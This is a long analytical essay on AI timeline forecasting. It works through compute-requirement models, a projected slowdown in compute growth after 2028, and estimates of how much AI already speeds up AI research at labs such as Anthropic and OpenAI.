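In this rough version, affordable compute overtakes the requirement around 2044. Cotra's full calculation reaches a 50% probability in 2052. Her curves flatten gradually instead of running straight until they hit a limit, and the medium-horizon requirement doesn't fall to 3×10^31 until 2100. Her other anchors also have different halving times and limits.

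Transformative AI might arrive before or after the compute for it becomes affordable. Cotra guessed that the two possibilities roughly cancelled out in the middle of the century and rounded the median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

### Assumed and measured growth

Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was very accurate, partly because two errors cancelled out. Grok 4 cost half as much as she expected for the largest training run, but each dollar bought two and a half times as many FLOP as she expected. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much too low.

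| Quantity in 2025 | Cotra's inputs | Grok 4, with threefold algorithmic progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $490 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10^17 | 10^18 |
| Physical training compute | 4×10^26 | 5×10^26 |
| Efficiency gain since 2020 | 6-fold | 240-fold |
| Effective compute (2020 algorithms) | 2×10^27 | 1.2×10^29 |

After five years, Cotra's forecast of effective compute was 1.7 OOMs too low, almost entirely because it underestimated algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent relatively little time on any of the inputs that determine speed. Alexander attributes the error to her main source, which measured progress towards matching AlexNet. That was already an easy task, and he says measured progress can be ten times faster on hard ones.

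Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, but that depends on whether her cap on total algorithmic gains is kept. If algorithms improve threefold a year but can still gain only three OOMs, they reach the cap in 2026. The lines in the rough version then still cross around 2044, because by then the shortage is in physical compute. Without the cap, the lines cross in 2032. Cotra's cap therefore mattered as much as her rate of algorithmic progress, though critics have discussed it much less.

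### The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model

Davidson published a related model in 2023. It also compares effective compute with a requirement, but it includes AI's contributions to research before that requirement is met. Alexander reports that this addition moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measured growth rates. In the comparison that Alexander reproduces, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold, or 1.03 OOMs. Davidson's original settings give about 2.5-fold annual growth in effective compute, and Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 give 2.6-fold. Alexander says that both had assumed 3.6-fold, which is probably a slip, since 3.6 is the measured figure for physical compute.

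Crox brought the estimate forward to 2030 by using the measured rates and changing the requirement. The two changes mattered about equally, though Alexander attributes the shift to the measured rates.

| Version of Davidson's model | AI able to automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
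| Crox's average over several scenarios | 2030 |

Crox lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms by extrapolating from current models. He put the best models of 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP and judged that they could automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model has six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so placing a current model on that scale determines how much compute full automation requires.

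The growth rates in this rerun have much better support than the requirement. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% of tasks was plausible for 2024 and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data. His scenarios gave full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, and little time remains for the first. Accepting only the measured growth rates gives late 2034, not 2030. That is within a year of the running example's median, but the agreement is partly luck because Davidson's model, unlike the running example, includes AI's help with research.

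### What moves the date most

The time until the frontier reaches a given requirement is the remaining distance in OOMs divided by the number of OOMs gained per year, so each OOM makes a larger difference to the date when progress is slow. An OOM takes about 2.4 years at Cotra's rate of 0.42 a year and 11 months at the running example's rate of 1.08. Kokotajlo accepted Cotra's framework but argued for a much lower requirement. Lowering her requirement by four OOMs brings the date forward by almost ten years at her rate and by less than four at the running example's rate. Kokotajlo later recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030.

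The next table changes one feature of the running example at a time.

| Change | Probability by the end of 2031 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | End of 2033 |
| Speed of 0.85 OOMs a year | 28% | Late 2035 |
| Speed of 1.4 OOMs a year | 47% | Spring 2032 |
| Range of 6 OOMs | 72% | Mid-2030 |
| Range of 20 OOMs | 22% | Mid-2038 |
| 10% beyond the range | 40% | Early 2033 |
| 40% beyond the range | 27% | Spring 2036 |
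| Bell curve instead of an even spread | 32% | Mid-2033 |

The probability by a given date depends most on the width of the range. Narrowing the range from 20 OOMs to 6 more than triples the probability by 2031, whereas varying the speed within plausible limits changes that probability by a factor of 1.65. Speed deserved more attention than it got in 2020, because Cotra's rate, in OOMs a year, was off by a factor of about 2.5. Forecasters now have a better measurement of speed but still know little about the requirement.

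Spending was another source of disagreement. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people, about half of them experts on existential risk or related topics, forecast some of the quantities Cotra used as inputs. In a version of her spreadsheet with lower inputs from the tournament, the most expensive run costs $35 million in 2025, and that cost then doubles every 8.4 years while hardware prices halve every 4.1 years. Physical compute therefore grows by 0.11 OOMs a year, compared with 0.27 with Cotra's inputs. Grok 4 cost 14 times as much as the spreadsheet's most expensive run for 2025, so there is little reason to give the slower path much weight now.

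### Uncertainty about speed

Cotra used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but a single path for affordable compute. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought her model was overconfident because it treated hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as fixed values instead of distributions that change over time.

If Cotra had given a one-in-four chance to threefold algorithmic progress without a limit, that case alone would have contributed 12.5 percentage points by 2032, when it reaches even odds in the rough version above. Her published forecast gave about 8% by 2030 from all cases together. Allowing for a much faster path, even an unlikely one, can more than double the probability of early arrival.

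In the running example, uncertainty about speed makes little difference. If there is a 50% chance that the speed is 1.1 OOMs a year, and a 25% chance each that it is 0.85 or 1.4, the probability of transformative AI by the end of 2031 is 37.1%, compared with 36.7% if the speed is certainly 1.1. Because the distribution is spread evenly over the range, probability rises in proportion to the distance covered. Only the average speed therefore matters until the fastest path leaves the range, and the average here is close to 1.1.

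Uncertainty about speed has a larger effect on the date when the estimate of the requirement is narrow. If a forecaster knew that transformative AI needed exactly 7.5 more OOMs, it would arrive in 6.8 years at 1.1 OOMs a year. With the three speeds above, it could arrive in 5.4 to 8.8 years, and all the uncertainty about the date would come from speed. A forecaster with a narrow estimate of the requirement therefore has more reason to model speed carefully than one who spreads the probability over 12 OOMs.

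### Errors in the conversion

The most damaging arithmetic error is counting algorithmic progress twice, by lowering the requirement each year while also raising the frontier's effective compute. In the running example, this adds 0.48 OOMs a year a second time, raising the speed to 1.56 OOMs a year. The yearly probability rises from 7.2% to 10.4%, and the median moves from the end of 2033 to late 2031.

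Mixing reference years can make the forecast date too late or too early. Converted to 2025 algorithms, Cotra's median requirement is 5.4 OOMs above Grok 4, so at 1.08 OOMs a year the frontier reaches it five years after Grok 4. Without the conversion, the distance is 7.8 OOMs and the answer is 7.2 years. If the forecaster converts the requirement but also credits Grok 4 with the efficiency gained since 2020, the distance shrinks to 3.0 OOMs and the answer to 2.8 years, more than four years sooner than without the conversion.

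A forecaster might also add growth factors instead of multiplying them. Adding fourfold and threefold growth to get sevenfold, instead of twelvefold, gives 0.85 OOMs a year and puts the running example's median in late 2035. The mistake is hard to spot afterwards because 0.85 is a reasonable rate, and matches the slow case that the previous section based on evidence. Converting every rate to OOMs a year before combining them prevents this mistake.

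## Allowing for a slowdown in compute growth

In the running example, physical training compute keeps growing fourfold a year until the frontier has crossed all 12 OOMs in early 2038, but nobody could pay for that much compute. If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, a single run will cost about $260 billion in 2030 and more than annual US GDP by 2034.

When the budget for the largest training run stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. A forecast that extends past about 2030 therefore needs a lower growth rate for the later years.

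### "This decade or bust"

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he had once thought it unreasonable to give the current decade a much larger share of the probability of AGI than any other. He changed his mind after deciding that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute instead of years. Moore's law at its best delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade, whereas Aschenbrenner expected about five in the four years after GPT-4 and more than ten over the whole decade.

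Much of this growth comes from gains that developers can make only once. They have gone from spending a million dollars on a model to planning clusters that cost $100 billion or more. Beyond a trillion dollars, their spending would be limited by the growth of the economy, which is about 2% a year. Chips improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised them for AI and switched to less precise arithmetic, but they can't keep halving the number of bits. Algorithms improved while companies hired rapidly. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and few such tenfold increases are possible before most suitable people work in AI.

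AI could prevent the slowdown by earning enough to pay for ever larger training runs, or by doing the research itself before companies run out of people to hire. If neither happens, growth probably slows between 2028 and 2032, and the yearly chance of transformative AI falls with it.

The argument is sound, but it is about the most likely year of arrival, which can be much earlier than the median year. Aschenbrenner accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median. "Or bust" is too strong for anyone whose distribution extends well beyond the orders of magnitude that developers will cover this decade.

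### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov quantified the slowdown using the chips and prices of actual training systems, including the costs of buildings, power and networking.

| Year | Training system | FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7×10^18 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1×10^21 | $22–28 billion |
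| 2028 | Continuation of the trend | 1.5×10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Continuation of the trend | – | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, computing power grows about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of a system rises 2.35-fold a year. If costs keep rising at that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but he thinks the 2030 figure probably can't be reached unless AI has become far more capable by then.

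If spending stops growing after 2028, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. At 3.55-fold a year, compute grows 2,000-fold in six years. At 1.4-fold a year, the same increase takes ln 2,000 / ln 1.4, or about 22 years, so the second 2,000-fold increase would finish around 2050.

It might also improve models less than the first did, because developers will run short of text. The 2028 system could train a model with 5×10^28 FLOP. Nesov estimates that a mixture-of-experts model trained with that much compute would do best with about 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might have 100 trillion good tokens and repeat them 14 times. In the experiments he cites, repeating data about five times works nearly as well as using new data, but further repetition helps less.

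Nesov's hardware forecast has held up well so far. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the Abilene site would reach the computing power of a million H100s that November, close to his figure. But he expected such a site to train models with about 4×10^27 FLOP, three times the highest outside estimate for any 2026 model.

### Would compute really grow only 1.4-fold a year?

In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader calculates growth from the supply of chips instead of from spending. Chip production could keep growing 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of chip area 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold. Nesov agreed that this rate was roughly plausible, and reached nearly the same one by assuming that spending grows 1.1-fold a year while price-performance improves 1.4-fold. At 1.56-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years and finishes around 2045.

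Nesov allowed for some growth in spending based on a comparison with the dot-com bubble. The bubble's largest projects cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. But he expects a crash in the early 2030s followed by a recovery, so 1.1-fold is an average over a period of uneven growth.

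Nvidia's profit margins could also shrink, making chips cheaper. Nesov answers that even removing 60% of a system's total cost would shorten the 22 years by less than three. If margins fell before 2029, the extra compute would arrive during the fast period and make the later slowdown look sharper.

Another reader thinks 1.4-fold may be too high. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so if spending on chips levels off, their research budgets will too, and price-performance might almost stop improving. Nesov replies that the long-run trend has continued through many changes in what drove it. That supports using the trend as a starting point, but it is weak evidence about a period when the industry's main source of growth has disappeared.

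These disagreements hardly affect the running example. Raising physical growth from 1.4-fold to 1.56-fold adds only 0.3 percentage points of probability a year.

The lag between compute and capability matters when forecasting the effects of a slowdown. One commenter expects that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, AI progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems, and researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the chips they already have.

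### How much more can companies spend?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion this year. Nesov's 2028 figure of $140 billion for a training system is less than a fifth of that, so it now looks affordable. His 2030 figure is more than the four companies' combined spending this year.

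The companies' cash from operations is growing much more slowly than their capital spending. In the first nine months of 2026, capital spending rose 93% to $496.7 billion, while cash from operations rose 24% to $498 billion, according to the Turkish site Hisse.net in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Capital spending used nearly all of that cash, whereas a year earlier it left $144 billion. If spending could grow only as fast as cash from operations, and price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, the compute they buy would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

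Companies can borrow to postpone that limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

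Shareholders are less patient, and the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Still, Bank of America thinks capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027, while Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall. These figures make a slowdown from lack of money unlikely before 2028, but they give little reason to expect rapid growth after that.

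### Limits on chips and power

The leading developers can't keep raising their share of the world's chips for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of them at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Sustaining fourfold growth after that would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop suddenly, because a constant budget still adds chips every year.

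Power limits growth in a similar way. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Tripling every year until the end of 2029 would take it to 154 gigawatts, about an eighth of US generating capacity.

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long developers wait at each scale of investment.

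| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

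Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time needed to complete a project. Because investors are unsure of the returns, they prefer to see how one expansion performs before paying for the next, so longer projects delay further investment. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if the 2025 trend continued, but around 2035 with these delays.

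The delay may be shorter than five years. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and investors in 2026 have financed new sites before seeing returns from the last ones. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to open in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, it projected that Hyperion would become the world's largest data centre in January 2028, with the computing power of 3.7 million H100s. Growth would still slow on that schedule. The largest data centre in July 2026 was projected to have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, so the record would grow about 2.2-fold a year until January 2028, compared with 3.3-fold a year since August 2024.

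Developers have also been training for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because developers would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. Reaching it would remove about 0.15 OOMs a year from the growth in training compute unless developers use more chips instead.

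### When algorithms depend on compute

A slowdown in chips could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model this connection. They write the length of task that AI can complete, Y, as a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves according to

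dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experimental compute speeds up progress more, and a larger β means that finding new ideas gets harder at a faster rate as algorithms improve.

Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the level where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast:

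growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If developers also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

Here γ is the exponent of about 0.454 that relates task length to training compute. Task length and compute have both grown at steady rates since 2019, which implies in this model that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length.

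Whitfill and colleagues forecast using only the past ratio between the two growth rates and a projection of compute. They estimate the ratio from OpenAI's record and base the projection on the company's spending plans to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. After 2030, they assume that growth continues at its 2029–2030 rate. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require happens after the slowdown.

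The delays lengthen further if each extra OOM of compute adds less to task length than the one before, as the data weakly suggest. The delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability then rises from two years to seven.

All these results depend on the assumption that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues check this by adding staff to the model, with OpenAI's workforce growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. AI that takes over the research and improves algorithms quickly without more compute would be a larger exception. Their model excludes this possibility by assumption, so it doesn't apply once AI starts doing this.

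We also can't infer from steady past growth that compute caused the progress, because anything else that grew steadily would explain it equally well. Anthropic's models have recently improved faster, but this doesn't settle the question because the company's compute spending also roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

The model shows why a forecaster who lowers the growth rate of physical compute shouldn't leave algorithmic progress at threefold a year. In the running example, algorithmic progress currently adds 0.79 OOMs for every OOM of growth in physical compute. At that ratio, if physical compute grew 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress would be only 1.3-fold a year.

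### The running example with a slowdown

Suppose that effective compute grows at 1.08 OOMs a year until the end of 2031, which gives a 36% chance of transformative AI by then. Physical growth then falls to 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold, a little above what strict proportionality implies. Together they add 0.32 OOMs a year:

log10(1.4) + log10(1.5) = 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.32

After the slowdown, each year adds 2.1 percentage points to the probability instead of 7.2, so it reaches 57% after 15 years, at the end of 2041, or 53% with 1.3-fold algorithmic progress. The median moves from the end of 2033 to mid-2038, and the frontier doesn't cross the whole range until 2052.

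Nearly two-thirds of the probability for those 15 years falls in the first five, as expected from Aschenbrenner's argument. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, its chance of arriving in 2032 is 3.4%, compared with 11.2% if compute growth had not slowed.

Five years of fast growth would take the largest training run to about 5×10^29 FLOP of physical compute, ten times what Nesov's $140 billion system could provide. After three more years of falling prices, the hardware would cost about $500 billion, or about $200 billion if training lasted nine months instead of three and a half months. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip production would allow a run of about 9×10^29 FLOP by 2030, with a range from 10^29 to 5×10^30. This growth is therefore physically possible, but close to the upper end of what companies could afford without a large increase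 in AI revenue.

The next table varies when the slowdown happens. In the gradual case, growth falls evenly from 1.08 to 0.32 OOMs a year between the end of 2028 and the end of 2034.

| Slowdown | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2041 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 72% | At least 80% | End of 2033 |
| At the end of 2028 | 21% | 32% | 42% | Mid-2045 |
| At the end of 2031 | 36% | 47% | 57% | Mid-2038 |
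| At the end of 2034 | 36% | 62% | 73% | End of 2033 |
| Gradual | 32% | 47% | 57% | Mid-2038 |

Moving the slowdown three years earlier delays the median by seven years, because each lost year of fast growth takes more than three slow years to replace. Whether the slowdown is sudden or gradual makes little difference. Forecasters should therefore put more effort into estimating when growth slows than exactly how it slows.

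The slowdown also has a larger effect when the compute requirement is higher. If transformative AI needs five more OOMs, it arrives in 2031 whether or not growth slows at the end of that year. If it needs eight, the slowdown delays it from 2034 to 2040.

### A deliberate limit on training

Governments or companies might also slow compute growth on purpose. If they limited the size of training runs, the largest runs would take longer to reach any given amount of compute, but the probability distribution over how much compute transformative AI requires would stay the same.

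Suppose an agreement freezes the largest permitted run, in FLOP, from the end of 2028 to the end of 2033. Algorithms would keep improving. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If progress continues at threefold a year for two and a half years and then at half as many OOMs a year, effective compute at the frontier still grows by 1.8 OOMs during the freeze. The probability of transformative AI by the end of 2033 is then 26%, compared with 40% in the example where growth slows at the end of 2031. A forecaster who gives such an agreement a one-in-four chance would get 37% by weighting the two cases accordingly.

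What happens after the freeze depends on whether companies keep buying chips during it. If they accumulate chips as fast as they would have without the freeze, developers could start much larger training runs as soon as it ends. The frontier would quickly gain the 2.1 OOMs of physical growth it had missed, and the probability would return to about 40%. A limit on chip production would prevent most of this catch-up. It would also leave researchers with less compute for experiments, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls towards zero if that compute stops growing.

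A fixed FLOP limit also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, regulators would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year to hold effective compute constant. A limit on pretraining loss would avoid these repeated cuts, but developers could comply with it and still advance the frontier through reinforcement learning.

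## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Once AI does part of the research, the frontier's speed depends on how capable AI already is, and so on how far along the scale of effective compute developers have come. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the frontier's effective compute, its speed in OOMs a year is

x′ = physical growth + algorithmic progress × m(x)

The multiplier m is 1 when AI gives no help and rises as AI becomes more capable. It applies only to algorithmic progress because data centres and chip factories take years to build, however fast the research goes.

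In the running example, a multiplier of 1 gives 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 OOMs a year. A multiplier of 2 gives 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56, which raises the yearly probability from 7.2% to 10.4%. Counting algorithmic progress twice by mistake produces the same figures, so using them requires evidence that AI has doubled the pace of that progress. The baseline rate also has to predate AI's help, as the threefold rate does, since it comes from models released up to 2023.

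### When progress feeds on itself

A multiplier of 2 makes progress faster, but progress accelerates without limit only if each gain in efficiency brings the next one sooner. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic efficiency, A, shows when this happens if R stands for all research effort instead of experimental compute alone:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If β is larger, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the growth in the AI workforce, and progress slows.

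For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings (three OOMs) take just under three years.

Research also needs experiments, and adding AI researchers doesn't add chips to run them on. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that R is proportional to the square root of each, the condition becomes λ/2 > β. With the same values of λ and β, each doubling then takes 11% longer than the last, and the three OOMs take more than eight years. Whether AI research speeds up or slows down can therefore depend on how much it needs experiments, which outsiders can hardly measure.

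### Three models of the feedback

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model starts from a compute requirement for AI that can do every task and assigns lower requirements to easier tasks. Its main input is the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. The frontier's effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. That share, together with the compute available for running AI workers and for experiments, determines total research effort. Research then improves software and hardware, which raises effective compute, and the calculation repeats.

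Most of the acceleration comes late in the gap. If AI does a share f of the work at negligible cost and people move to the remaining tasks, a research team does 1/(1 − f) times as much work. That is 1.25 times as much at 20% automation, twice as much at 50% and ten times as much at 90%. Davidson's central gap of four OOMs takes 3.7 years to cross at 1.08 OOMs a year, but two years if the multiplier averages 3.

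Davidson accounts for diminishing returns with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which steady progress requires ever more research. Compute for experiments is a separate input, so cheap AI labour can't completely replace it.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the feedback to the whole economy. AI automates work, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner sets investment to maximise people's consumption over time. By default, full automation requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP, within a range from 10^33 to 10^41. If those figures assume 2025 algorithms, the default is 9.8 OOMs above Grok 4, and the running example gives a 65% chance that transformative AI requires no more than that.

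In GATE, too, returns to software and hardware research diminish, and adjustment costs keep the planner from building chip factories too quickly. The planner pays for research separately from the compute that trains and runs models, so GATE can represent a shortage of compute for experiments only as a lower return on research spending. The planner also foresees the benefits of automation perfectly unless the user switches on an uncertainty option. Real investors lack this foresight, which is a reason to expect the planner to invest too early. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

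The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model first forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The user chooses how long a task the automated coder should be able to complete, then extrapolates the past relation between task length and effective compute to estimate the compute required. The AI Futures Project thinks this relation should curve upwards until task length becomes infinite, but users can choose a straight line instead.

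The choice of task length is largely a guess. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one. With the exponent of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, this change lowers the requirement by about one OOM, or roughly a year of progress in the running example. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because the right task length is unclear. For example, if AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, and the excess over 1 doubles every six months, they will be five times as fast after 18 months.

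Once the automated coder arrives, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less as compute for experiments runs short, so further acceleration depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Some simulations go from a fully automated researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades until developers get more chips.

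Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, used it to estimate a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year, then raised this to 30% based on his own judgement. He raised the chance of it following within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and partly because companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

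### METR's study of Anthropic

All three models need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

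Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, the rough doubling mentioned earlier, has a slightly wider range. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

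These figures describe total progress, while the multiplier in the running example applies only to algorithms. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has raised the total speed about 1.7-fold, which would take the running example from 1.08 to 1.83 OOMs a year. With physical growth still at 0.60, algorithmic progress would have to rise from 0.48 to 1.23 OOMs a year, a multiplier of about 2.6. This assumes that index scores still rise by a constant amount for each OOM of effective compute.

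The estimate depends heavily on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With the same 80% share, 1.4 implies a multiplier of about 1.7. The unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged.

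METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later change in pace look bigger. But some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended.

The index also consists of well-specified tasks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani explain that a program or a language model can grade such tasks, unlike "messy" work, whose goals are hard to define. Someone who thinks transformative AI depends mainly on messy work should use a multiplier smaller than 2.6.

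Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. One sceptic in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the published report "is missing too much". Critics in the same article also question how independent METR can be when it needs Anthropic's cooperation.

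The redactions make the headline figure less certain than its interval suggests. But Anthropic had no obvious reason to want METR to announce a dangerous acceleration weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's own statement is broadly consistent with METR's finding.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much research work the company's agents can do alone. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of assignments to launch them and 25% of assignments to write code for serving models.

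OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A success rate on separate tasks also doesn't translate directly into a multiplier. An agent that completes half the tasks saves little time if people must check everything it produces, or if the other half determines when the project finishes.

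OpenAI's results suggest a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI estimates that the industry has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is only 17% faster. If algorithms account for all the difference, the multiplier is about 1.4. The comparison probably understates the acceleration, because Epoch AI's estimate already includes recent progress.

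OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If research progress varied as the square root of experimental compute, losing 30% of the compute would slow it by 16%, which implies that the agents speed up research by a factor of about 1.2. The square root is only an illustration, but the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents have already tripled the pace of research.

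Between the 1.4 for OpenAI and the 2.6 for Anthropic, a multiplier of about 2 is a reasonable central estimate for today's frontier.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

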